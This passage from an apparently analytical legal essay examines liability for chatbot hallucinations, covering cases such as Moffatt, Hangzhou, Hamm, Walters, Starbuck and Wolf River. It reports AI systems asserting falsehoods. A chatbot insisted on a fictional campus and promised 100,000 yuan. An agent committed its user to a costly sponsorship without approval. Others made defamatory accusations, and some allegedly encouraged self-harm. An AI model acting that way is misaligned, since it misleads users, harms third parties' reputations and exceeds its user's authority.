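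The best-known part of the decision concerns whether Air Canada was responsible for what its chatbot said. The airline argued, without explaining why, that it could not be liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Rivers paraphrased this as a claim that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". He held that the chatbot was part of the website and that the airline was responsible for everything on its website. The airline's argument would have been just as strange about a human employee, because employers are normally responsible for what their staff tell customers.

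*Moffatt* is weak authority. Small-claims decisions do not bind courts, and this one rested on written submissions from an airline employee and a claimant who had no lawyer. Nobody established what technology the chatbot used. Barry Sookman, a Canadian technology lawyer, cites a report in the Canadian Bar Association's magazine that Air Canada had not built the chatbot with AI. If so, the error was probably in an answer that a person had scripted, and the case is poor evidence of how courts will treat hallucinations.

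Sookman also regrets that the tribunal explained so little about why Air Canada was negligent. He thinks the airline could have tried to show that it had carefully trained and tested the chatbot, and he expects later defendants to do so. A commentary by the law firm DLA Piper, *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026), suggests that courts are effectively holding companies strictly liable for what their chatbots tell website visitors. In *Moffatt*, however, the tribunal applied a negligence test, which the airline failed by offering no evidence. For a deployer that keeps no record of its testing, strict liability and negligence would lead to the same result.

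### The Hangzhou case

A Chinese provider of a general-purpose chatbot did present evidence of its precautions, and won its case. On 29 June 2025, a user asked the chatbot about applying to a university, and it described a campus that does not exist. According to the Chinese legal daily 浙江法治报's *全国首例生成式AI“幻觉”引发侵权之诉* (2026), the user objected, but the chatbot repeated that the campus was real and said that he would receive 100,000 yuan if its content was wrong. It conceded the error only when he supplied admissions information from the university's website, and then suggested that he sue in the Hangzhou Internet Court. He sued there for 9,999 yuan.

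The court dismissed the claim in December 2025, and neither side appealed. CTILS's *Chinese AI Service Provider Found Not Liable for Generating AI "Hallucinations"* (2026), written by lawyers at King & Wood Mallesons, cites a notice of 29 December 2025 in which the court said the judgment had already taken effect. Sixth Tone's *AI Developer Not Liable for Hallucination Errors*, a news story from January 2026, also places the dismissal in December. Ivy Liang, of the law firm Gowling WLG, dates the judgment to January 2026, but the court's notice rules that out.

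The court classified the chatbot as a service rather than a product, so the user had to prove fault. It divided the provider's duty of care into three parts. A provider must strictly prevent content that the law prohibits. It must warn users prominently that answers may be inaccurate, with a specific and timely warning when something important is at stake. And it must use the technical measures common in its industry to make answers more accurate. The court found that this provider had displayed warnings on the welcome page, in the user agreement and on the chat screen, and had used retrieval, which the court counted as a common industry measure.

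In a comment printed in 浙江法治报, Tsinghua University law professor Cheng Xiao explains the difference between the first and third parts. The provider must prevent prohibited content and is at fault whenever it appears, but it only has to use a reasonable method to ensure accuracy.

The user would have lost even under strict liability, because he could not prove a loss. He said that the false answer had made him miss the chance to apply and spend money on checking it and suing, but he supplied no evidence, and the court found that the answer had not affected his decision. The court's analysis of care therefore did not change the result, though it is the part that a company deciding on safeguards will study.

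The difference from *Moffatt* partly reflects what each firm could check. Air Canada wrote the fare rule and needed only to make its chatbot repeat it. The Chinese provider faced questions on every subject, and CTILS reports that the court thought the provider was technically unable to review every answer for accuracy. A furniture shop whose chatbot answers questions about the shop's own returns policy is much closer to Air Canada. The Hangzhou court also said that providers need stronger safeguards in sensitive fields such as healthcare, psychological counselling and emotional companionship.

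Still, the court's test requires a provider to adopt the usual kinds of measures, and the King & Wood Mallesons account mentions no error rate. It lists the provider's multiple layers of guardrails and the security filings and assessments that Chinese rules require. Completing a filing is not evidence that a chatbot answers accurately. The use of retrieval is also weak evidence of care, because retrieval failed here on a question that the university's own website could have answered.

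### When a chatbot's words bind the firm

The statement about the 100,000 yuan was a promise as well as being false. If a promise is binding, the firm has to keep it, however careful the firm was.

Companies usually make promises through agents. In law, an agent is a person who agrees to act for another, the principal, under the principal's control. An agent acting within their authority can commit the principal to a contract. Software cannot agree to a role or owe anyone loyalty, so courts normally treat it as a tool of whoever uses it. Sookman traces this approach through older cases. In *Century 21 v. Rogers*, a British Columbia judge adopted a statement from Sookman's textbook that a computer has no volition and that the necessary intention comes from programming and using it. In *State Farm v. Bockhorst* (1972), an American appeal court held an insurer to a policy renewal that its computer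 had produced.

The American judges reasoned that a computer does only what its programmers direct. That reasoning is harder to defend for a language model, because its developer cannot predict each reply and the shop that rents it can predict even less. A firm could therefore accept that software is a tool and still deny that it meant to make a particular promise. Courts already deal with similar denials about human staff. If a shop puts an employee at the refunds desk after privately telling him never to approve a refund, his approval can still bind the shop. He has apparent authority because the shop's conduct led the customer to reasonably believe that he had permission.

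Because the doctrine developed around people, a court may prefer to treat the chatbot's words as the firm's own. Either way, it is useful to ask what the firm did to present the chatbot as able to make this kind of commitment, and whether it was reasonable to believe the commitment. A shop that puts its logo on a chatbot, calls it customer service and lets it issue refunds has given customers good reason to believe what the chatbot tells them about returns. They have much less reason to believe an offer unrelated to the firm's normal business. Sixth Tone describes a Chinese security guard who received a chatbot's offer to sign his poetry for 100,000 yuan, with a proposed signing date, but the deal never materialised.

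Statutes on electronic commerce remove the objection that no human agreed to the deal. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act of 1999, which nearly every American state has adopted, defines an "electronic agent" as a program that initiates or responds to a transaction without a person reviewing it. Such a program can form a contract with a customer, or with another program, even if no employee saw the terms. It is not an agent in the sense described above, and the act leaves most questions about the contract's content to ordinary law. The federal E-SIGN Act of 2000 also protects contracts made through electronic agents, but only if the program's action is legally attributable to the party to be bound. The statutes therefore do not settle whether a chatbot's hallucinated promise binds the firm.

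A contract requires an offer, an acceptance and consideration, meaning that each side gives something in exchange. If the sofa shop's chatbot tells a customer that sale items come with free returns, and the customer buys the sofa on that basis, a court could treat free returns as part of the bargain. If the chatbot makes the same promise a week after the sale, the customer has normally given nothing for it, so there is no contract. If a customer coaxes the chatbot into offering the sofa for a dollar, the customer may not be able to enforce the offer, because courts do not usually let buyers accept an offer they know is a mistake.

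The Hangzhou court gave four reasons why the provider did not owe the 100,000 yuan. First, AI is not a legal person, so it could not act as the provider's messenger, agent or representative. Second, the provider had not used the model to make or convey such a promise. Third, ordinary expectations and business practice did not make it reasonable to rely on a randomly generated promise. Fourth, the provider had never indicated that it was willing to be bound by what the model generated. The second and fourth reasons would be much weaker for a shop that had connected its chatbot to its refund system and invited customers to arrange returns there.

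The choice between contract and misrepresentation also affects the amount of damages. Contract damages give the customer the value of the promise, while misrepresentation damages aim to put the customer in the position they would have been in without the false statement. The Chinese user would have received 100,000 yuan under the contract measure and nothing under the misrepresentation measure. In *Moffatt* the two measures gave roughly the same amount, because the tribunal measured the loss as the missing discount.

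### The Hamm ruling

A German case from 2026 comes closer to strict liability. Two doctors who appear in public as "Dr. Rick" and "Dr. Nick" run Aesthetify, which offers cosmetic treatments. Neither is a formally qualified specialist (*Facharzt*) in plastic surgery. When asked in April 2025 whether they were, the chatbot on the company's website said yes. In reply to two more questions, it gave them specialist titles that do not exist. All three answers ended by offering an appointment.

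Verbraucherzentrale NRW, a consumer association, sent Aesthetify a warning letter demanding €260 for its costs and a promise, backed by a penalty, not to repeat the statements. Aesthetify switched the chatbot off, then had it changed in two ways. A new instruction told the model to answer neutrally when a question contained the word *Facharzt*, and a filter removed the word from its replies. The company admitted the error but refused to make the promise or pay the costs, and the association sued.

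On 12 May 2026 the Higher Regional Court of Hamm ordered the company to stop making the statements and to pay the €260. A culpable breach of the order can lead to a fine of up to €250,000 or detention of the managing directors. Because the association sued under Germany's law against unfair competition, it only had to show that the company had made a misleading commercial statement that could influence an average consumer's decision. It did not have to prove carelessness or find a patient who had lost money.

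Aesthetify argued that the statements were not its own because the chatbot worked autonomously and no human had decided on the answers. The court replied that a company can act through technical means. Germany's Federal Court of Justice had already ruled in 2021 that a company was acting when its software generated contract documents for users without human involvement. The Hamm judges attributed the statements to Aesthetify because it had chosen to run the chatbot and could control how it communicated, as its quick repair showed. This reasoning suits language models better than that of the 1972 insurance case, because it does not require anyone to have directed the particular reply.

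Using the repair as evidence of control is unlikely to discourage firms from fixing their chatbots in this setting, since a firm that left the error in place would soon face fines. American courts generally exclude evidence of later repairs as proof of negligence or a defect, but they can admit it to prove control if the defendant disputes control.

The court added that Aesthetify would have lost even if it were liable only for failing to take reasonable precautions. People considering a cosmetic procedure want to know whether the doctor is a specialist, and the company had itself advertised the specialist titles of other doctors it had employed. It should have expected the question and the risk of a hallucinated answer. The error was easy to fix, so the company could reasonably have fixed it before launch. This argument is fair for a question that a clinic could have predicted, although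 it involves some hindsight, because almost any single error is easy to filter once somebody has pointed it out. A deployer that tests its chatbot on its customers' most common questions would probably catch many such errors. The court left open whether a firm is responsible for false answers that a user provokes with leading questions.

The case also shows that accurate source documents do not guarantee accurate chatbot statements. Aesthetify said that a contractor had trained the chatbot only on the company's own texts, such as web pages and FAQs. The association did not concede that point, but both sides agreed that the texts contained nothing false about the two doctors' qualifications. The court also held Aesthetify responsible for the contractor's work, though their contract may determine who finally bears the cost.

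The judgment was not final when issued, and the court allowed an appeal to the Federal Court of Justice. *Verbraucherzentrale Nordrhein-Westfalen e.V. v. Aesthetify GmbH* (2026), a case summary by the law firm CMS, listed the judgment as not final as of June 2026. DLA Piper described the case that month as on appeal, but permission to appeal does not show that Aesthetify filed an appeal. DLA Piper also wrote that the court had held the doctors liable, but the order is against their company.

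### AB 316 and degrees of autonomy

California's AB 316, in force since 1 January 2026, bars defendants from arguing that an AI "autonomously caused the harm", according to the text in Public.Law's *Civil Code section 1714.46*. It applies to any defendant that developed, modified or used AI that allegedly harmed the claimant. Defendants may still present evidence about causation, foreseeability and the fault of others. The Senate clarified what they could still argue in amendments of 2 September 2025, according to the California Legislature's analysis.

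In *Governor signs bill that will help ensure accountability for AI harm* (2025), Assemblywoman Maggy Krell, the bill's author, pointed to chatbots that had coaxed children into self-harm or suicide. False returns policies were not the main worry. The law firm Baker Botts calls the prohibition "narrow but targeted", which seems right because a shop can no longer argue that the model acted on its own, but can still argue that the error was unforeseeable, that the developer caused it, or that the customer should have checked. A customer suing for negligent misrepresentation must still prove carelessness, so a firm with evidence like the Chinese provider's could defend itself on that point in California too. DLA Piper knew of no American decision comparable to *Moffatt* or the Hamm case as of June 2026.

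In *Acting with AI*, Yao (2026) proposes allocating responsibility according to who controlled the plan. When a person uses AI step by step as a tool, the ordinary rules for defective products and warnings would apply. When the person and the system plan together, Yao draws on the rules for contractors, professional advice and negligent misrepresentation. If the system departs from any plan the person approved, Yao compares it to an employee on a "frolic", who has strayed so far from the job that the employer is no longer liable for their actions, and would also apply strict product liability.

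Yao illustrates a disputed commitment with a case reported by the *New York Times*. Sebastian Heyneman asked an AI agent to arrange a speaking slot or some meetings at the World Economic Forum in Davos. Overnight, the agent agreed on his behalf to a corporate sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs. Heyneman said he could not pay, the organisers threatened to bar him, and he eventually paid almost €4,000 to attend. For Yao, the crucial question is whether Heyneman had ever shared in a plan that included a large payment, and the main evidence is the interaction log. Yao would expect a "reasonable agent" to check its constraints, be open about uncertainty, ground its actions while running and keep detailed logs.

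Mukherjee and Chang (2026), in *Operational Agency*, propose that courts treat an AI system's pursuit of goals as a proxy for intent, its predictive processing as a proxy for foresight, and its safety architecture as a proxy for the standard of care. Courts would then use a causal graph to divide responsibility among developers, deployers and users, without treating the AI as a legal person. Mukherjee and Chang also note that Roman law held masters liable for their slaves' commercial dealings to an extent that depended on what the masters had authorised.

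These proposals make most sense for systems that can spend money or sign contracts, where it is often unclear what the system is permitted to do. They add little to a dispute over a returns policy, because the shop chose to let a chatbot answer the question and an expert's study of its safety architecture would cost more than the disputed purchase. The frolic comparison could also help deployers in the wrong cases, since the replies that stray furthest from the approved documents look most like frolics. Yao's use of strict product liability would then move the loss to the developer, which usually doesn't know the shop's returns policy.

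### When a disclaimer defeats reliance

A disclaimer can help a firm in three ways. It can be evidence that the firm took care, as in Hangzhou. It can be a contract term that excludes liability, although consumer law in many countries restricts such terms. It can also show that the customer did not reasonably rely on the chatbot's answer. This last use matters most for negligent misrepresentation, because the claim fails without reasonable reliance, even if the firm was careless.

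None of the three decisions tested whether a specific warning would protect a firm from a claim by a customer who relied on its chatbot and lost money. Sookman notes that Air Canada did not appear to rely on any website disclaimer. The airline mentioned terms in its tariff, which sets out its conditions of carriage, but never gave the tribunal a copy. The Chinese user could not show that he had lost anything, and the German association did not have to show that any customer had relied on the chatbot.

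Under the reasoning in *Moffatt*, a general disclaimer looks weak for a firm answering questions about its own terms. If a customer need not follow a link to the correct rule, telling the customer to "check important information" should not help the firm much more. The Hamm court went further and found no basis for Aesthetify's argument that consumers know chatbots make mistakes and therefore check the answers. The judges thought that many people trust a computer's answer because they expect machines to make fewer errors than humans, and that Aesthetify would hardly have used a chatbot if its customers distrusted it. They offered no survey evidence for this either, but a firm that invites customers to use its chatbot will struggle to argue that believing it was unreasonable.

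The Hangzhou judges expected users to be more sceptical. A judge of that court, commenting in 浙江法治报, advised the public to use generative AI as an aid to writing and searching, not as a reliable authority or a substitute for their own decisions. That advice is sensible for a general-purpose chatbot describing a university that its provider doesn't run, but it fits an airline's chatbot less well, because customers have no better authority on the airline's rules than the airline.

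Suppose the sofa shop is choosing a warning. A sentence deep in the terms of service is unlikely to change what a reasonable customer believes, since most customers never see it. "AI answers may be inaccurate" beneath the chat window is easier to see, but it appears under every answer, true or false, so customers can't use it to tell which ones to check. The shop's strongest option is a message shown with any answer about returns, before the customer pays: "Some sale items are final. Check the returns line on your order." A customer who reads that and ignores the order page would struggle to show reasonable reliance. The message would also prevent some of the losses.

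Whether a customer's reliance is reasonable also depends on the stakes and the plausibility of the answer. It is reasonable to believe an ordinary returns period without checking, but less reasonable to believe an offer of 100,000 yuan from a chatbot that has just described a non-existent campus. A customer who already knows the correct rule has not relied on the false one, even if there was no warning.

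### Which safeguards pay, and why small claims matter little

| Rule | What helps the firm most | Safeguards it rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Negligent misrepresentation (*Moffatt*) | Evidence of care, or proof that the customer should have checked | Accurate source documents, tests on common questions, specific warnings |
| Fault with industry standards (Hangzhou) | Common technical measures and visible warnings | Retrieval, warnings on several screens, records of both |
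| Ban on misleading statements (Hamm) | Never making the false statement | Testing before launch, a narrow filter, or withdrawing the chatbot |
| Contract and apparent authority | Clear limits on what the chatbot can agree to | A confirmation step before refunds or orders |
| AB 316 | Evidence on causation, foreseeability or others' fault | None in particular |

The Hangzhou rule comes closest to rewarding appearances, because a provider can satisfy much of it by adding standard technology and warnings, whatever its error rate. Ivy Liang advises providers to keep a "litigation‑ready compliance record" that includes incident logs and dated versions of the warnings on screen. Engineers could use the logs to find errors, but the old warnings are mainly useful to lawyers. Under *Moffatt*, a firm that checks its chatbot against its own policies has evidence to show a tribunal and also makes fewer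 mistakes. However, the tribunal in *Moffatt* did not indicate how much testing would have been enough.

Cases this small may never produce a clear standard. Moffatt's claim took about 15 months from the first refund request, and a statement from an engineer about the chatbot's testing could easily have cost Air Canada more than the $812.02 it had to pay. A sensible firm will often pay such a claim or defend it cheaply, so courts seldom hear evidence about which safeguards work. Class actions can combine many small losses, but a misrepresentation claim usually depends on what each customer read and believed, which makes such claims hard to combine.

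Most victims never reach a tribunal. Bilanz's *Hilfe, falsche Info vom Chatbot! Wer jetzt haftet* (2026) describes a Swiss father who asked the chatbot of the mobile provider GoMo about roaming charges before his daughter went to France. It told him that her plan included up to three gigabytes of data. She used much less but was still billed 44 francs. GoMo offered to cancel the charge only if she moved to a plan costing five francs more. Its parent company, Salt, refunded the money after a consumer programme on Swiss public radio took up the case. Without the programme, GoMo might have gained 44 francs or a more expensive subscription from its chatbot's mistake.

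Even a firm that pays every customer who wins a claim owes modest sums. A safeguard that costs $100,000 a year would have to prevent 124 awards the size of Moffatt's every year to pay for itself. As the worked example in the previous section showed, it takes few paid claims to make a disclaimer the better buy. A firm may still correct its chatbot to avoid bad publicity or repeated complaints, but liability is then only a small part of the reason.

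Cases like the one in Hamm change firms' incentives because a consumer association can act before any customer proves a loss, and a repeated error can cost the firm up to €250,000. The association can check a chatbot by asking it three questions. But an order against particular statements mainly gives the firm a reason to block those statements. Aesthetify did so with a filter that removed the word *Facharzt* from every reply, so its chatbot could no longer use the title even for a doctor who held it.

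## False statements about other people: defamation

A customer who gets a wrong returns policy from a chatbot could lose money, so has some reason to check it. But if a chatbot falsely tells a homeowner that the state is suing a solar company for deceiving customers, the homeowner can hire another installer without checking. The company loses the sale and may never learn why. It can sue whoever published the statement for defamation.

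Defamation claims over AI statements are still rare. The Volokh Conspiracy's law blog post *Two New Large Libel Models Lawsuits* (2026) counts nine filed in American courts by June 2026. Some cases end without a ruling on the statement itself. For example, the fiddler Ashley MacIsaac sued Google over an AI summary that he said falsely described him as a convicted sex offender, but later dropped the case, according to The Canadian Press' *Nova Scotia musician Ashley MacIsaac ends Google defamation lawsuit* (2026).

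### The elements, applied to a language model

Judge Adams (2026), in *Starbuck v. Google LLC*, lists five elements of defamation under Delaware law. The statement must be defamatory, the defendant must have published it to a third party, it must refer to the claimant, the third party must understand its defamatory character, and there must be an injury. American claimants must generally also prove fault.

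To prove publication, a claimant only has to show that someone else received the statement. That is easy against a newspaper, which prints the same text for everyone. A chatbot writes a new answer each time, and often only the firm's logs show who received which one. If a man types his own name into a chatbot and takes a screenshot of the reply, he has shown what the model can produce, but he may be the only person who read that reply. Tedone (2026), a lawyer comparing American and English law, sees the same difficulty in England, where a claimant must show serious harm to their reputation. That is hard if the statement reached only one person, who didn't believe it.

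The statement must also be one that a reasonable person could understand as fact. Firms argue that no reasonable person treats a chatbot's output as fact when an on-screen disclaimer warns of mistakes.

A model has no state of mind that a court can readily examine, so the claimant must show that the people who built or ran it were at fault. Negligence in defamation means failing to take the care that a reasonable publisher would take, so a team that skips an obvious test may be negligent. Actual malice means publishing a statement while knowing that it is false, or with reckless disregard for whether it is, and despite the name it doesn't require spite. A team may have acted with actual malice if it knows its system keeps falsely calling a particular man a murderer and leaves it running unchanged.

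Under the First Amendment, public figures must prove actual malice by clear and convincing evidence. If the defendant is a company, they must prove that the people responsible for the publication acted with actual malice. Private claimants usually need to prove only negligence.

Damage can be lost business, a worse reputation or distress. Under a rule called defamation per se, many American states presume some damage when a statement accuses a person of a crime.

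### Walters v. OpenAI

The first detailed American ruling concerned a false answer that ChatGPT gave to an unusually sceptical reader, the journalist Frederick Riehl. He was researching a lawsuit that the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun-rights group, had filed against Washington State's attorney general. *Walters v. OpenAI, L.L.C* (2025), a case summary by the law firm Loeb & Loeb, recounts that ChatGPT accurately summarised the passages of the complaint he pasted in. When he gave it a link to the full complaint, ChatGPT replied that it could not open documents online, but after he tried several times it described an invented case in which the radio host Mark Walters was accused of embezzling the foundation's money. Riehl already had the real complaint, and within 90 minutes he had established that the answer was false.

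Walters sued OpenAI in Georgia. In May 2025 Judge Tracie Cason granted summary judgment to the company on three independent grounds.

The first was that the answer had no defamatory meaning. Cason considered how a reasonable reader in Riehl's position would have understood it. That reader had seen OpenAI's repeated disclaimers, knew from experience that ChatGPT could invent things, and had just been warned that it could not read the document. Riehl himself had not believed the accusation. Because that last warning concerned the very request that produced the false answer, Cason's reasoning gives less support to general disclaimers than if she had relied on them alone.

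On fault, Walters had no evidence of what a reasonable publisher in OpenAI's position would have done, or that OpenAI had done less. His lawyer argued, according to ABA Journal, that a prudent man would not release a system that makes up false statements about people. Cason answered that a publisher is not negligent merely because it knows it can make mistakes. Otherwise a developer would be strictly liable for every error, however much care it took. OpenAI's expert testified that the company led the industry in reducing such errors, and Walters offered no expert to contradict him. Cason also counted the warnings as part of OpenAI's care. She found that Walters was a public figure for this purpose, so he had to prove actual malice, a higher standard that he also failed to meet.

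The third ground was damages. Walters conceded that he had suffered none, which defeated any presumption of harm. He could not get punitive damages, partly because he had not first asked for a correction, as Georgia law requires.

A commentary from AEI, an American think tank, argues that the ruling gives AI companies an incentive to reduce falsehoods. The ruling does reward effort, but the law professor Eric Goldman points out in *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination* that OpenAI is so dominant that it in effect sets its own industry standard. None of the passages he quotes from the order gives an error rate. He adds that if disclaimers are enough to defeat these claims, the claims have little future. A claimant with an expert and real losses would test the industry standard and the disclaimers much harder than Walters did.

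### The Munich ruling on AI Overviews

AI Overviews are the AI-written summaries that Google places above its search results. In January 2026, searches combining the name of a Munich publisher with a German word for a fraud scheme produced summaries stating that the company was known for dubious practices. They also described subscription traps and invoices for services such as directory listings, sent after phone calls that never took place. *Google Found Responsible for AI-Generated Search Results*, a newsletter article, reports that Google's autocomplete had suggested adding the word for "scam", and that the system had confused the publisher and its subsidiary with other companies.

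On 28 May 2026 the Munich Regional Court issued a preliminary injunction against Google. Google had argued that it only aggregated other people's information and, like a search engine, should be liable only after someone notified it of an obvious violation. According to the trade publication PPC Land, the judges treated the AI Overviews as Google's own statements because the system had combined material from several sites into a new, structured answer, and Google alone controlled the algorithms that did so. Some of the claims appeared on none of the cited pages. German courts treat search engines leniently because people need them to find their way around the internet, but the judges thought people did not need AI Overviews.

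They also worried that the publishers would otherwise have nobody to sue, since the cited websites had never made the accusations. That argument is strong for an invented claim but weaker when an Overview accurately repeats a website's lie, because the victim can sue the website.

The Hamm court had reasoned similarly about control when it held a clinic responsible for its chatbot about two weeks earlier. In 2025, the Frankfurt Regional Court had also accepted that Google could be liable for a false Overview, but it found that the Overview in that case was not false when read in full.

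Google said that readers know not to trust AI blindly and can check the links. The judges replied that each Overview was "a self-contained statement with independently comprehensible content", as translated in Connor's report for Deutsche Welle. Nothing in the text suggested that it was unreliable. German media law already protects people from false headlines on the assumption that many readers never reach the article, and the court applied the same reasoning to readers who don't open the links. Unlike Riehl, most people who search for a publisher don't have the relevant documents at hand. Tedone expects the reasoning in *Walters* to become harder to sustain as people come to trust AI more.

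The injunction forbids Google from repeating specified claims about the two publishers in its Overviews, but does not require it to make Overviews more accurate in general. Each violation can bring a fine of up to €250,000 or detention of Google's managers for up to six months, and the order is not confined to Germany. The publishers did not have to prove fault, because German law does not require it for an injunction, but they did not receive damages.

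Google said it would appeal. *Google Found Responsible for AI-Generated Search Results* predicts that the case will reach the Federal Court of Justice. But German procedure does not allow appeals to that court in preliminary injunction cases, so a ruling there would require a full lawsuit.

### Starbuck v. Google

Robby Starbuck, an American conservative activist, says he spent almost two years warning Google before it published the statements he is suing over. In December 2023 he complained on X that Bard, Google's chatbot at the time, had falsely linked him to a white supremacist. A Google employee corresponded with him, but in February 2024 she wrote that her attempts to help had failed and that she had resigned. On 31 July and 12 August 2025 he sent letters that reached Google's legal department. His suit concerns 22 statements made between 14 August and 17 October 2025. They include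 false accusations of sexual assault and a false claim that he was convicted for a shooting. Google does not contend that any of the statements is true.

Google moved to dismiss, arguing that Starbuck had not properly alleged publication, actual malice or damage. It did not rely on Section 230, the federal law that protects websites from liability for other people's content. It also accepted, for the purposes of the motion, that AI output can be defamatory, so Adams did not have to decide that question. She denied the motion in full on 24 July 2026.

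At this stage, Delaware requires only that the claimant's success be possible, which explains why Adams did not reject two doubtful statements by Google's AI. Starbuck alleges that the AI told him it had given false statements about him to 2,843,917 users. Google objected that he was asking the court to believe an AI he was calling a habitual liar. Adams replied that she could not assume the figure was wrong before discovery. She also declined to disregard the AI's "admission" that Google had deliberately designed it to harm people whose politics its executives disliked. Neither statement is good evidence of what it describes, since a chatbot can invent a usage figure or a confession as easily as a conviction. Google's logs and internal messages should be far more informative.

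The letters are a better reason for letting the case continue. Walters had no evidence that anyone at OpenAI could have known that the answer Riehl received would probably be false. If Starbuck's letters identified the false claims, and the people responsible for Google's AI saw them and did nothing, he could have evidence of actual malice. Adams had not seen the letters and did not know what they said. Google argued that notifying its lawyers was not the same as notifying its engineers, but she was not yet convinced that policing the output was outside the legal department's responsibilities. Starbuck will still have to prove what the responsible people knew.

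Adams also put off ruling on the disclaimers, because she had no evidence of their wording, their prominence or who had seen them. Starbuck is still far from winning. Walters also survived a motion to dismiss, as the law firm Haynes Boone notes, but lost after discovery.

### Wolf River Electric v. Google

Unlike Walters, Wolf River Electric, a Minnesota solar installer, can name customers who believed a false statement about it and took their business away. In September 2024 its managers found an AI Overview stating that the state's attorney general was suing the company over deceptive sales practices. No government body had ever sued it. According to PPC Land, Google's system cited four sources, none of which mentioned Wolf River. Some of the summaries also advised readers to file complaints with the attorney general, and the company says several customers did.

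The complaint lists cancelled contracts worth $388,000. One customer abandoned a $150,000 purchase even after Wolf River's chief executive explained that the Google results were false. This seriously weakens the argument that warnings prevent harm, because a general note about AI mistakes would probably do even less to reassure a customer than a specific denial from the company. The note on some of these summaries described generative AI as experimental and was visible only to users who clicked "Show more".

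Wolf River appears to be a private claimant, so it should need to prove only negligence. It attributes $24.7 million of losses in 2024 to the false statements and later estimated its total damages at $110 million to $210 million. Those sums far exceed the value of the contracts it has documented, and it would have to show that its other lost customers also left because of Google.

The latest reported ruling decided only which court should hear the case. Google had moved it from state court to federal court. According to The Volokh Conspiracy's *Google Missed Key Deadline in Suit Alleging Google's AI Libeled Business* (2026), Google had 30 days to do so after receiving a letter in March 2025 that put the losses at $24.7 million, but it waited until June. In January 2026, Judge Jeffrey Bryan sent the case back to Minnesota's courts. No court has yet ruled on whether Google was negligent.

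### What a complaint changes

Before anyone complains, a public figure will struggle to show that anyone at the firm knew about a particular false statement. After a complaint, each time the chatbot repeats the statement may be evidence of actual malice. A private claimant can also use an ignored complaint to argue negligence. In the earlier budget example, a complaint raises q, the chance that the firm has to pay, but mainly for claims by the person who complained.

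Suppose a system invents serious accusations about 1,000 people and ten of them complain. Blocking ten names might cost $5,000. A checker that compares every accusation with its sources might cost $100,000 and protect 800 of the 1,000. If courts hold the firm liable only for what it repeats after a complaint, the firm can remove most of its legal exposure by blocking the ten names for $5,000, which leaves the other 990 people unprotected.

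A complaint channel is therefore worth having, if the firm acts on the complaints. The Munich publishers sent Google a formal legal letter on 2 February 2026. Google replied from its complaints address that it could not process the letter and directed them to an online form, which they completed. Eight days later, a similar summary still appeared. The court rejected Google's argument that it could be liable only after notice, and added that Google had received notice anyway and had not acted.

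Correcting one false statement may achieve little, because the model can later generate a different one. Starbuck first complained about a supposed link to a white supremacist, and the later statements were mostly about sexual misconduct and crime. The author James Keene says he first complained to Google in May 2025, when its Overviews described him as serving a life sentence. According to Bot Mutiny's *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026), a federal judge in Illinois let part of his claim proceed in September 2026, treating whether a disclaimer had appeared as a disputed fact. In October Keene amended his suit to allege that an Overview repeated the claim about a life sentence in June 2026 and that another called him a former "drug-dealing kingpin" in September. If the allegations are accurate, Google's Overviews were still making false claims about him sixteen months after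 he first complained.

### Filters on people's names

Blocking the name is more reliable. In late 2024, users noticed that ChatGPT broke off its reply whenever it was about to write certain names. One was Brian Hood, an Australian mayor who had threatened to sue OpenAI in 2023 because ChatGPT falsely said he had gone to prison for bribery. Another was Jonathan Turley, an American law professor who had publicly complained about a false accusation of sexual harassment. OpenAI said that a tool had flagged a third name, David Mayer, by mistake, but it did not fully explain the others.

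Hood had helped to expose the bribery scandal, but the filter stopped ChatGPT from saying so. Blocking one David Mayer also stopped ChatGPT from naming others who shared his name, even if they had never complained. The technologist Jeffery Battle sued Microsoft after its Bing search engine confused him with Jeffrey Battle, a convicted terrorist. A filter that blocked both spellings would have kept Bing from attributing the conviction to the wrong man, but it would also have hidden the conviction of the right one. The court sent the lawsuit to arbitration, so the case produced no guidance on what Microsoft should have done.

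Sergii Grybniak's suit against Google and X shows how blocking a person's name could deprive the public of useful information. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) accused him of fraud over a sale of crypto tokens. A court found that he had sold unregistered securities but made no finding of fraud, and he settled without admitting the allegations, paying a $100,000 penalty. He says that the companies' chatbots wrongly reported a court finding of fraud and continued to do so after he complained. Blocking his name would remove that error, but it would also remove information that a future investor could reasonably want. It would be better for the chatbots to distinguish what the SEC alleged from what the court decided, but that is much harder to automate.

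Name filters are unlikely to lower the general error rate, since the underlying model remains just as likely to invent an accusation about someone whose name isn't filtered. They mostly protect people who discover the problem and know how to complain. A small business that loses customers to a false summary may not discover the summary or know how to complain about it.

A check on the cited sources would protect more people. Before displaying an accusation, the system could confirm that at least one source names the person or company and supports the claim. Checking for the name alone should have stopped the summary about Wolf River, because none of its four cited sources mentioned the company. It would not catch Grybniak's problem, because the documents name him and discuss fraud.

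The Munich approach gives firms a stronger incentive to build such a check, because they are responsible for a false summary before anyone complains. That incentive is still weak if courts usually just order the firm to stop making one set of claims. Damages for negligence could be a stronger incentive. If Wolf River's case reaches a jury, its lawyers could ask why Google published an accusation against a company that none of the cited sources mentioned, and how much it would have cost to check them for the company's name.

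## Harmful conversations: product liability

Defamation law requires a false statement about someone, which the conversations in the lawsuits over suicides often don't contain. The families complain that a chatbot agreed with a user's despair, gave accurate information about methods, or kept talking when it should have stopped. Product liability fits these complaints better because it applies to unreasonably dangerous products, whether or not their output is true. Claimants must first persuade a court that a chatbot is a product, then show that a design flaw or missing warning caused the harm.

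### Design defects and missing warnings

American courts use two tests for a design defect. Under the consumer-expectations test, a product is defective if it is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect in foreseeable use. In *Soule v. General Motors* (1994), California's Supreme Court limited this test to cases that jurors can judge from everyday experience. Jurors don't need an expert to tell them that a stepladder shouldn't fold under a person's weight. A parent might also expect a homework chatbot not to discuss suicide methods with a sixteen-year-old. But few people have settled expectations about how a chatbot should answer an ambiguous remark in the fourth hour of a conversation.

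The risk-utility test, which resembles Hand's formula, weighs a design's dangers against its usefulness and the cost of making it safer. The Restatement (Third) of Torts, an influential summary of American law, requires the claimant to identify a reasonable alternative design, meaning a feasible safer version. States apply different rules. Under *Barker v. Lull Engineering* (1978), a claimant in California can use either the consumer-expectations test or the risk-utility test. Under the latter, once the claimant shows that the design caused the injury, the manufacturer must prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. Florida's Supreme Court kept the consumer-expectations test in *Aubin v. Union Carbide* (2015) and does not require an alternative design, though offering one gives the jury a concrete comparison.

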